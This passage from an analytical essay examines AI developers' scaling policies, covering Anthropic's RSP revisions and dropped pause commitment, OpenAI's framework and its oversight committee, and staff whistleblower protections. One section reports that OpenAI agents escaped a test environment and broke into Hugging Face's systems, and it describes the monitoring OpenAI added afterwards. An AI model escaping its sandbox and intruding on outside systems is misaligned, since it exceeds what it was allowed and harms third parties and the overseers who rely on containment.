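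At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest changes. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. He can reject the recommendation or decide without the group, which according to the framework cannot "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the group's chair, and appoints its members for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision, but OpenAI does not need the board's approval before a release. At both companies, therefore, management can normally release a model without anyone else's consent.

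The last step is publication. For a major release, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each category and its reasons for going ahead. If the model is rated High, OpenAI also describes the safeguards. Anthropic publishes its Risk Report with some passages removed and must disclose each removal. Both companies can withhold trade secrets and information that might help an attacker, and this sometimes includes the evidence readers most want to see.

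### Did the RSP require Anthropic to restrict Mythos?

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

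The RSP did not require this restriction. It had no threshold for cyberattacks, and version 3.0 had removed the general promise to withhold models until their safeguards were adequate. The remaining promises to delay a release apply only when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model over the automated-research threshold, and they also depend on what competitors are doing. Anthropic did not say until November that it had met that threshold. On 2 April it had clarified that it was free to pause even when the RSP did not require it, and said that this had always been true.

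Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. "Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5" (June 2026) announced that safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. In effect, the company had followed an unwritten if-then commitment: if a model is this good at hacking, the company keeps it from the public until the safeguards are ready. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, the model's hacking skills would not have made the release a breach of the RSP.

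Two months after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's Risk Report still did not list cyberattacks as a core threat. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify, but thinks the company needs to deal with them in practice. Under OpenAI's framework, the company would have had less discretion, because a model rated High for cybersecurity must have safeguards against misuse before release.

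### How fast is twice as fast?

Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for automated research, which it can cross if automation doubles the speed of AI progress. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency normally each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

Suppose computing power still only triples, and AI has to supply the rest by speeding up research. Efficiency must then improve by a factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27 within the year, which equals three normal years of efficiency gains (3 × 3 × 3). In this example, AI has to triple the speed of efficiency research to double the speed of overall progress.

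Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much more labour it would take to triple the speed of AI research. Research requires both labour and computing power for experiments, and an AI assistant provides only labour. If both inputs matter equally, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the speed would take 3² = 9 times as much labour.

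Cotra allows for research on efficiency to speed up by a factor of two to three, which gives a range of about four to nine. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She calls this estimate very uncertain, and it would be higher if experiments mattered more than labour. Still, it is close to the roughly twelvefold boost that Anthropic's staff have informally reported.

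The definition in version 3.0 of the RSP referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier than doubling the rate of progress, so Anthropic ruled out that reading in April. In July it addressed the case in which AI merely makes up for a slowdown elsewhere.

The comparison is also difficult. Anthropic has to compare current progress with the fastest progress it saw, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. It also has to compare current progress with what it would expect today without AI, which nobody can observe. And it has to judge whether automation plausibly explains much of the difference, when it has also been adding staff and chips. Anthropic says it wants to identify the beginning of dramatic "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever better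 AI systems, and admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

### A determination about future models

In February 2026, Anthropic was already finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed the earlier version of the threshold, and said that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

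The company was less certain in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unredacted version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which had access to that version, calculated from one of its indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. With the policy's example figures, this would mean a gain of about 76-fold in a year (9 to the power of 1.97), compared with the 81-fold gain that counts as doubling. The phrase "less than a factor of 2" was true, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to doubling.

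METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

In a separate assessment, METR estimated that progress up to October was roughly twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. On the policy's example figures, the gain in a year could be anywhere from 17-fold to 729-fold. This range is too wide to settle whether Anthropic has crossed the policy's threshold, although Cotra concluded from the same assessment that it had.

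Anthropic based its release decision on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the decision through the documents the company filed with the US financial regulator before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

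On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. But in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company said, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The RSP allows for such a forecast because the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress.

Using forecasts makes sense here because the research behind a faster trend is already finished by the time the trend shows up in test scores. But outsiders have little chance of checking a forecast. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help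 other developers move faster.

### Models at work before release

A developer's own staff can use a model for months before the public sees it. In July 2026, Anthropic was using its most capable model, which it called Model 2, only internally. Model 2 was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers both models and has a section on the review a model goes through before internal use.

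The RSP requires a Risk Report to cover an internal model if it could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. A report must always cover models that do large-scale research without human involvement. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analysed. The model can already be in use during those 30 days.

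OpenAI faced such risks in the summer of 2026. Some of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, a different model, Astra, did so well in hacking tests that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

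Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more details. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also begun to monitor all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. This monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false.

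These measures were substantial, but some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. That fell short of OpenAI's promise, in its framework, to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could argue that the promise did not yet apply, because it had said only that Astra might be Critical.

In 2025, however, OpenAI had treated the same kind of uncertainty about biology as enough reason to apply the full safeguards for a High model. Applying the level above High is much more disruptive, because it means stopping work rather than adding filters. A company that is unsure whether its model has reached that level will therefore be under more pressure to decide that it hasn't.

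Anthropic has also paused, at a different point in the process. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei presents the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he wants in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

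Anthropic did not write the pause into its policy, and version 3.4 was still the current RSP when the company updated its policy page on 2 December. Amodei still rejects a halt to AI development. While general release is paused, Anthropic can still use new models internally, where they can speed up the research that led it to declare the threshold met.

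## Can a company rewrite its own policy?

Anthropic can change any promise in its RSP with the approval of its own board, without the agreement of customers, regulators or the public. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change, and the board decides after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no vote. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, record the differences in a changelog and keep the current text on its website. California's SB 53 adds duties when a developer changes its compliance framework, but the RSP is a separate document.

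### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic's board has used this power often.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research, replaces detailed lists of safeguards with general standards, and allows six months between full rounds of tests instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and drops a promise to define the tests for each safety level one level ahead |
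| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrites the whole policy, removes the pause commitment, and adds Risk Reports and the Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the automated-research threshold and the company's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the LTBT request outside reviews of Risk Reports and gives it a veto over the reviewers |
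| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Requires Anthropic to show the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees rather than all regular staff, and to disclose each redaction to the public |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter. Version 3.2, for instance, gave the Trust powers that management had kept. Other changes loosened a rule that Anthropic had found hard to follow. Anthropic admitted in its 2024 review that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the new version doubled the interval to six months. The company said the short deadline had forced its teams to rush. The delay was trivial, and outsiders know about it only because Anthropic disclosed it.

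The May 2025 change is more troubling. The ASL-3 security standard covers protection of a model's weights from theft. Until then, it covered theft by any insider except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and had to meet the standard for the first time.

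Anthropic argued that this protection was unnecessary. It was worried about large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards, and it thought a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. This is plausible, although a thief could also publish the weights and give everyone access at once. Karnofsky, who by then was advising Anthropic on the RSP, later gave a more practical reason, which was that the company could not realistically have stopped such employees in the time it had. Anthropic seems to have changed the standard partly so that it could meet it.

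OpenAI had rewritten its own framework a month earlier, adding the clause that lets it lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn report that experts were divided (*OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, complained that OpenAI was quietly reducing its commitments by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models, but he was happy overall to see an update. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic, took the clause about competitors as a sign that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone".

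The article also reports that OpenAI previously refused to release any model rated above "medium" risk and would now release models rated "high". This is a smaller change than it appears, because the old rating took safeguards into account, while the new one is based on what the model could do without them.

### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's central promise was to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. The first sentence of version 2.2 of its policy called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

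The first version of Anthropic's policy already let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Version 2.0 made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. This clause was in a footnote, but GovAI points out that it made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle.

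Version 3.0 removed both the promise and the footnote. Anthropic now promises to delay a model over the automated-research threshold only when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors are careful. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if its competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its competitors do or if it is well ahead. The two approaches differ most when Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, because the old policy would have required it to keep its safeguards and the new one lets it go ahead.

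Anthropic also weakened some more specific promises. It dropped a requirement to write an "affirmative case" that the risks were acceptable, which would have applied once a model could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It turned a high security standard for model weights, roughly RAND's level 4, into a recommendation to the industry. The company kept the ASL-3 protections it already had, so the rewrite mostly affected models that did not yet exist.

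Some of those models may now be close. Version 3.0 sets its automated-research threshold at two years of AI progress in one year, which had been Anthropic's working definition of the highest research threshold in the old policy. In November 2026 the company said it had met a slightly revised version of this threshold. Under version 2.2, it would then probably have had to either pause or use the escape clause, since Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready in time.

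### Would a lone pause make anyone safer?

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that AI safety is a collective-action problem, in which choices that make sense for each company leave everyone worse off. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

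Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to pause. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if either proceeds and 2 percent if both pause. Each gains 12 points commercially if both proceed, or 10 if both pause and keep selling their existing models. If only one proceeds, it takes the whole market and gains 20, while the other gains nothing. Because each developer also cares about catastrophe, it subtracts one point for every percentage point of risk. If both proceed, for example, each ends up with 12 − 10 = 2.

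| | B pauses | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | Risk 2%; A gets 8, B gets 8 | Risk 10%; A gets −10, B gets 10 |
| **A proceeds** | Risk 10%; A gets 10, B gets −10 | Risk 10%; A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If A promises to pause whatever happens, B gets 8 by pausing or 10 by proceeding, so it proceeds. A has then given up its business without lowering the risk, which stays at 10 percent.

If A instead promises to pause only as long as B does, B can no longer proceed alone. It must choose between a joint pause, which gives it a payoff of 8, and a race, which gives it 2. So it pauses, and the risk falls to 2 percent.

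This result depends on how much B cares about the risk. If B doesn't care at all, it gets 12 from a race and 10 from a joint pause, so it will proceed whatever A promises. If B subtracts two points for every percentage point of risk, it gets 10 − 4 = 6 from a joint pause and 20 − 20 = 0 from proceeding alone, so it will pause even if A has promised to pause unconditionally. With these numbers, the conditional promise does better only if B subtracts between 0.25 and 1.25 points for each percentage point.

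Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If he is right, even a conditional promise may not persuade them to pause. Some evidence suggests that others are more open to slowing down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably when Amodei proposed it in September 2026. But they could praise the proposal without committing to it.

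A pause might also lead other developers to take the danger more seriously. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the concern is genuine. He would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and would resume development only if that failed, as slowly as possible. In the example, he hopes A's pause would persuade B to give the risk more weight.

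The example also assumes that a lone pause doesn't reduce the risk. If A is far ahead, or its own models are the main source of danger, its pause might lower the risk from 10 percent to 6, though A would still lose money. This is a good reason for Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead. But if a lone pause let careless developers set the pace, as Anthropic fears, it could raise the risk above 10 percent. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows which case is closest to the truth.

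A conditional promise works only if A and B can each see what the other is doing, which gets harder with more developers. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors applies only if all the relevant ones are careful. If there were five, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of being careful, the chance that all five were careful would be about 33 percent (0.8^5).

The collective-action argument supports conditional promises over unconditional ones. But version 2.2 was already conditional, since its escape clause meant that Anthropic would pause unless its competitors went ahead without equivalent safeguards, so the company needed other reasons to replace it.

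### The argument over version 3.0

One reason was that the evidence was less clear than Anthropic had expected. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the test results would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, the results were often inconclusive, as with the quick biology tests. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to study biological risks further, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

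Anthropic also thought that no company could meet the highest standards by itself. RAND describes its top level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic had never fully defined its higher safety levels, so it could have defined them to be easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was more concerned about how the old policy affected people inside the company. If they found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to pause, perhaps for years, so they were under enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself.

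He also thinks goals work best when they are difficult but achievable. The ASL-3 target for resisting jailbreaks got many departments to cooperate on something they might otherwise have neglected. The higher levels were too daunting to create the same urgency. He preferred to change the policy early, because abandoning it at the last moment would have taught other companies that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient.

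These are strong reasons for revising the safeguards that Anthropic required, but weaker reasons for removing the consequence of not having them. Any rule that attaches serious consequences to a finding will put pressure on the people who have to make it. Under version 3.0 those people can be more candid, but finding a serious risk may no longer lead Anthropic to stop anything.

GovAI analysts Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the new version at first but later came to view it more favourably. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and explain why. They preferred the last option because it was honest and because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they thought a real pause would have been a credible warning that might have led others to act, and they did not expect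 a Risk Report admitting unacceptable risk to have the same effect.

They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without copying the Risk Reports. They think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain level. And if collective action is the real problem, they argue, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. The payoff table supports this argument. If a law took three points from any company that proceeded, B would get 7 instead of 10 by proceeding while A paused, so it would prefer the 8 points from a joint pause.

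Other critics object that Anthropic had made the old promise sound firmer than it was, and the record supports them. Version 2.2 stated the promise in its opening sentence and the exception in a footnote. Even in the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic described its earlier commitment as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which is hard to reconcile with the footnote. GovAI says that many people took the promise to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for this impression. Yet Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 explains the rewrite at length without using the word "pause".

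The argument continued in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI included the rewrite in a list of nine criticisms of Anthropic. Amodei replied on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the exchange. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of the matters on Calvin's list better. The RSP was not among them, and he defended the changes to it as necessary for flexibility.

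Amodei's best example was Mythos. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin 2026), he said that Anthropic first had models of this class in February, about four months before their general release. He estimated that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

The example supports his case for flexibility, since the RSP did not require the delay. But it also weakens the case against lone pauses, because Anthropic delayed a release by itself and remained a leading developer. Delaying a release sets a company back much less than a halt to development, which might have lasted years under the old policy. Still, a company with a lead can apparently delay a release for a time without losing its place, and Anthropic could have promised to do that.

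### What is a promise worth if its maker can change it?

Even a promise that the board can amend binds most people in the company. A product manager who wants to launch a model early cannot rewrite the RSP, and the chief executive cannot do so without the board. Large changes can take a long time. Karnofsky began pushing for the ideas behind version 3.0 in February 2025, a year before it took effect. Smaller changes can be much faster. Version 2.2 came six weeks after version 2.1.

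The amendment rule would protect outsiders better if it required notice. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, so the public could comment only afterwards. Anthropic did clarify two passages in April after readers pointed out problems. With a notice period, people could object while the old promise was still in force, and it would be harder for the company to amend a rule it was about to break. If the RSP had required 30 days' notice in May 2025, the exclusion of insiders would not have applied when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The company would have had to meet the stricter standard, delay the release or openly break its promise.

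Written records make small changes visible. Few readers would have noticed the exclusion of insiders, which was an edit to a footnote, without Anthropic's changelog and marked-up comparison. Anthropic published the least detail about the most important change, version 3.0. The changelog entry for that version is two sentences and a link to the announcement. In May 2026, Anthropic's list of versions included marked-up comparisons for version 2.2 and all three versions after 3.0, but not for 3.0 itself.

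A policy change can damage a company's reputation once people know about it. Calvin was still citing the loss of the pause commitment eight months later, and GovAI notes that people may now have less confidence in Anthropic's new promises. This gives companies some reason to keep their word, but also a reason to promise less. A developer that has only ever promised to keep risk "acceptable" can lower its standards without amending anything, and will attract less criticism than one that deletes a specific commitment. Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits instead of assuming that any loosening is dishonourable, but people rely on a commitment because they expect the company to keep it even when it would rather not.

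Anthropic's newest promises lack even the protection of the amendment rule, because they are outside the RSP. Amodei announced in November 2026 that, besides pausing general releases, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Over six generations of models, the waiting periods would total only 84 days.

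Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe it could not do so safely. In a sense this restores the pause commitment, but without a threshold or a procedure for deciding when to stop. He hopes to formalise the company's voluntary measures over time. Until then, Anthropic can drop them without a board vote or an entry in the changelog.

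## Who enforces a policy inside the company?

A scaling policy needs people inside the company who can refuse when everyone else wants to go ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have given this job to officers or committees with very different powers.

| Enforcer | What it can stop | Reports to | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Development and release decisions that need the officer's approval | Unclear from the RSP | Unclear from the RSP |
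| Anthropic's board | Changes to the RSP, and Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | Shareholders | Shareholders and the LTBT, which each elect some directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same Risk Reports, and Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers | Nobody above it | Trustees choose their successors, but a large majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Nothing by itself | The chief executive | OpenAI's leadership |
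| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Any release | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | The same board |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Release of a model above a threshold | Management | Presumably management |

### Anthropic's officer, board and Trust

The Responsible Scaling Officer has the widest duties. The officer approves decisions about models, checks major contracts against the RSP, makes sure the policy gets enough resources and handles complaints that the company has broken it. Jared Kaplan took over the post from Sam McCandlish in October 2024, according to the website AI Productivity. Both co-founded Anthropic, and Kaplan is also its chief science officer, so he was enforcing limits on models he was helping to build.

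If an employee complains that a release broke the RSP, the complaint could therefore go to the officer who approved it. To avoid this, Anthropic lets staff go instead to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and a board member must be available to receive complaints about the officer's own conduct. But Anthropic doesn't specify in the RSP who can appoint or dismiss the officer. A co-founder is probably secure enough to refuse the chief executive, but a less prominent officer might not be.

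The board receives a quarterly update on all complaints and must hear promptly about any that prove justified and involve a material safety risk. Its greatest power, to replace the chief executive, comes from company law rather than the RSP.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Under the structure the company described in 2023, the trustees have the right to elect a share of the board that would eventually grow to a majority. The Trust could change Anthropic's leadership through those directors, but that would be a slow way to stop an imminent release.

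In April 2026 the Trust gained power over outside reviews, which brings it closer to individual decisions. It can demand a review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must also brief it regularly. But a review doesn't delay a release. The Trust normally receives a report after management has approved it, and the reviewers then have about a month to comment. Unless marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the Trust can expose a bad decision but can't prevent it.

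### Committees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group but not the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt any release. The committee's members are directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business.

Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal governance bodies. The February 2025 version of its framework gave three examples: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. In 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, led the first, and its chief operating officer co-chaired the second. Such councils can stop a hurried product team but are much less likely to stop the company's leaders, who run them. Google DeepMind also has no equivalent of Anthropic's Trust.

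### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI's committee is unusual because its power comes partly from promises to public officials. OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee nonprofits, pressed it to change the plan. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a version in which the nonprofit controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission.

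Both officials obtained the same central promise. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

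Under its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI must write the committee's "effective approval right" over safety matters into a contract between the nonprofit and the company. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. OpenAI must also give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

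These promises preserve the committee's power but don't require the committee to use it. OpenAI would break them if it released a model that the committee had halted, or quietly took away the committee's authority. It would not break its promise about halting releases if the committee approved a dangerous model. OpenAI also did not promise to keep the Preparedness Framework, so it can still loosen the framework's thresholds.

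California's attorney general could then take OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which both sides have accepted for disputes. The agreement sets no fines, so the attorney general would probably seek an order making OpenAI comply. The state also kept its other legal rights, including its general powers over charities. Delaware's announcement mentions no court or penalty, but under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Members of the public probably can't enforce the California agreement themselves, because its terms apply only to OpenAI and the attorney general.

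Early warning may be more useful to the officials. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission or control, and its senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

Campaigners who had opposed the restructuring had mixed views of the outcome. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calls it contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but also "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal. Page Hedley, a former employee who helped to organise the campaign, welcomed the committee's power to halt releases. He was less impressed by the nonprofit's right to appoint and dismiss the company's directors. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that the two boards were identical except for Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, so the nonprofit's directors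 would mostly be exercising this right over themselves. OpenAI promised that within a year at least one more director would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

### What can employees do?

Committees depend heavily on what management shows them. The people who run the tests may know about a missing result or a safeguard that doesn't work, so companies need to give them a way to report it.

Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its RSP anonymously. It promises to investigate, document its findings and protect the person who made the report from retaliation. In March 2026 it published its internal rules for such reports, which expanded the reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. Anthropic can choose whether to tell the public about a serious breach that it confirms. OpenAI's framework also allows any employee to raise concerns about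 compliance, and the company told Axios that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" (*OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

Employees can also speak publicly if their contracts allow it. OpenAI used to ask staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company and were tied to their shares. In 2024 it said it would release past employees from these agreements, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited the company for this but warned that staff might still fear being fired or sued.

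Anthropic promises in the RSP not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause must leave them free to reveal that it exists. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years, 100 million people saw his warnings on social media, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Publicity on this scale can hurt a company, but an employee who resigns can no longer object when the company makes its next release decision.

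Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees ("covered employees") for reporting a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

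The Act defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. This excludes contractors, outside advisers and most of a developer's own staff, for example a salesperson who discovers that a customer has access to an unfiltered model, or an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety.

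Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments to the bill for narrowing who is eligible for protection. "Illusion" is too strong, because the safety staff the Act covers are the people most likely to have the evidence. California's general whistleblower law also protects other employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or their superiors. It does not protect them when they report a danger that breaks no law. That could include a breach of Anthropic's RSP, since the company meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework.

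### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of mishandling sensitive information. It alleged a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its policies but gave no specifics, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). On 9 October the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

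The researchers had published their own account the day before, in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the company's norms at the time. They deny leaking information to the press about a new type of model that would be harder to monitor.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. Wang says OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni was working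 with other companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor. He says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three of them for putting safety before its short-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing OpenAI's evidence, and both accounts may be partly true. The researchers write that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", so they could have broken a rule that they reasonably thought didn't apply. Employees who don't know how much they may tell an auditor will probably say less, so the researchers' request for clear written rules is sensible whatever the reason for their dismissal.

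SB 53 may not help them. Much of their work probably makes them covered employees, but the Act does not protect disclosures to METR. They would have to show that OpenAI punished them for a protected report to someone else, such as a manager.

An earlier case at OpenAI involved Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom the company dismissed in 2024. He says he received an official warning for sending the board a memo about poor security. thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, sees this as part of a pattern of treating concerns as disloyalty. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. But if his account of the warning is accurate, the company penalised an employee for informing the people who were supposed to supervise management.

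### Lapses that companies have admitted

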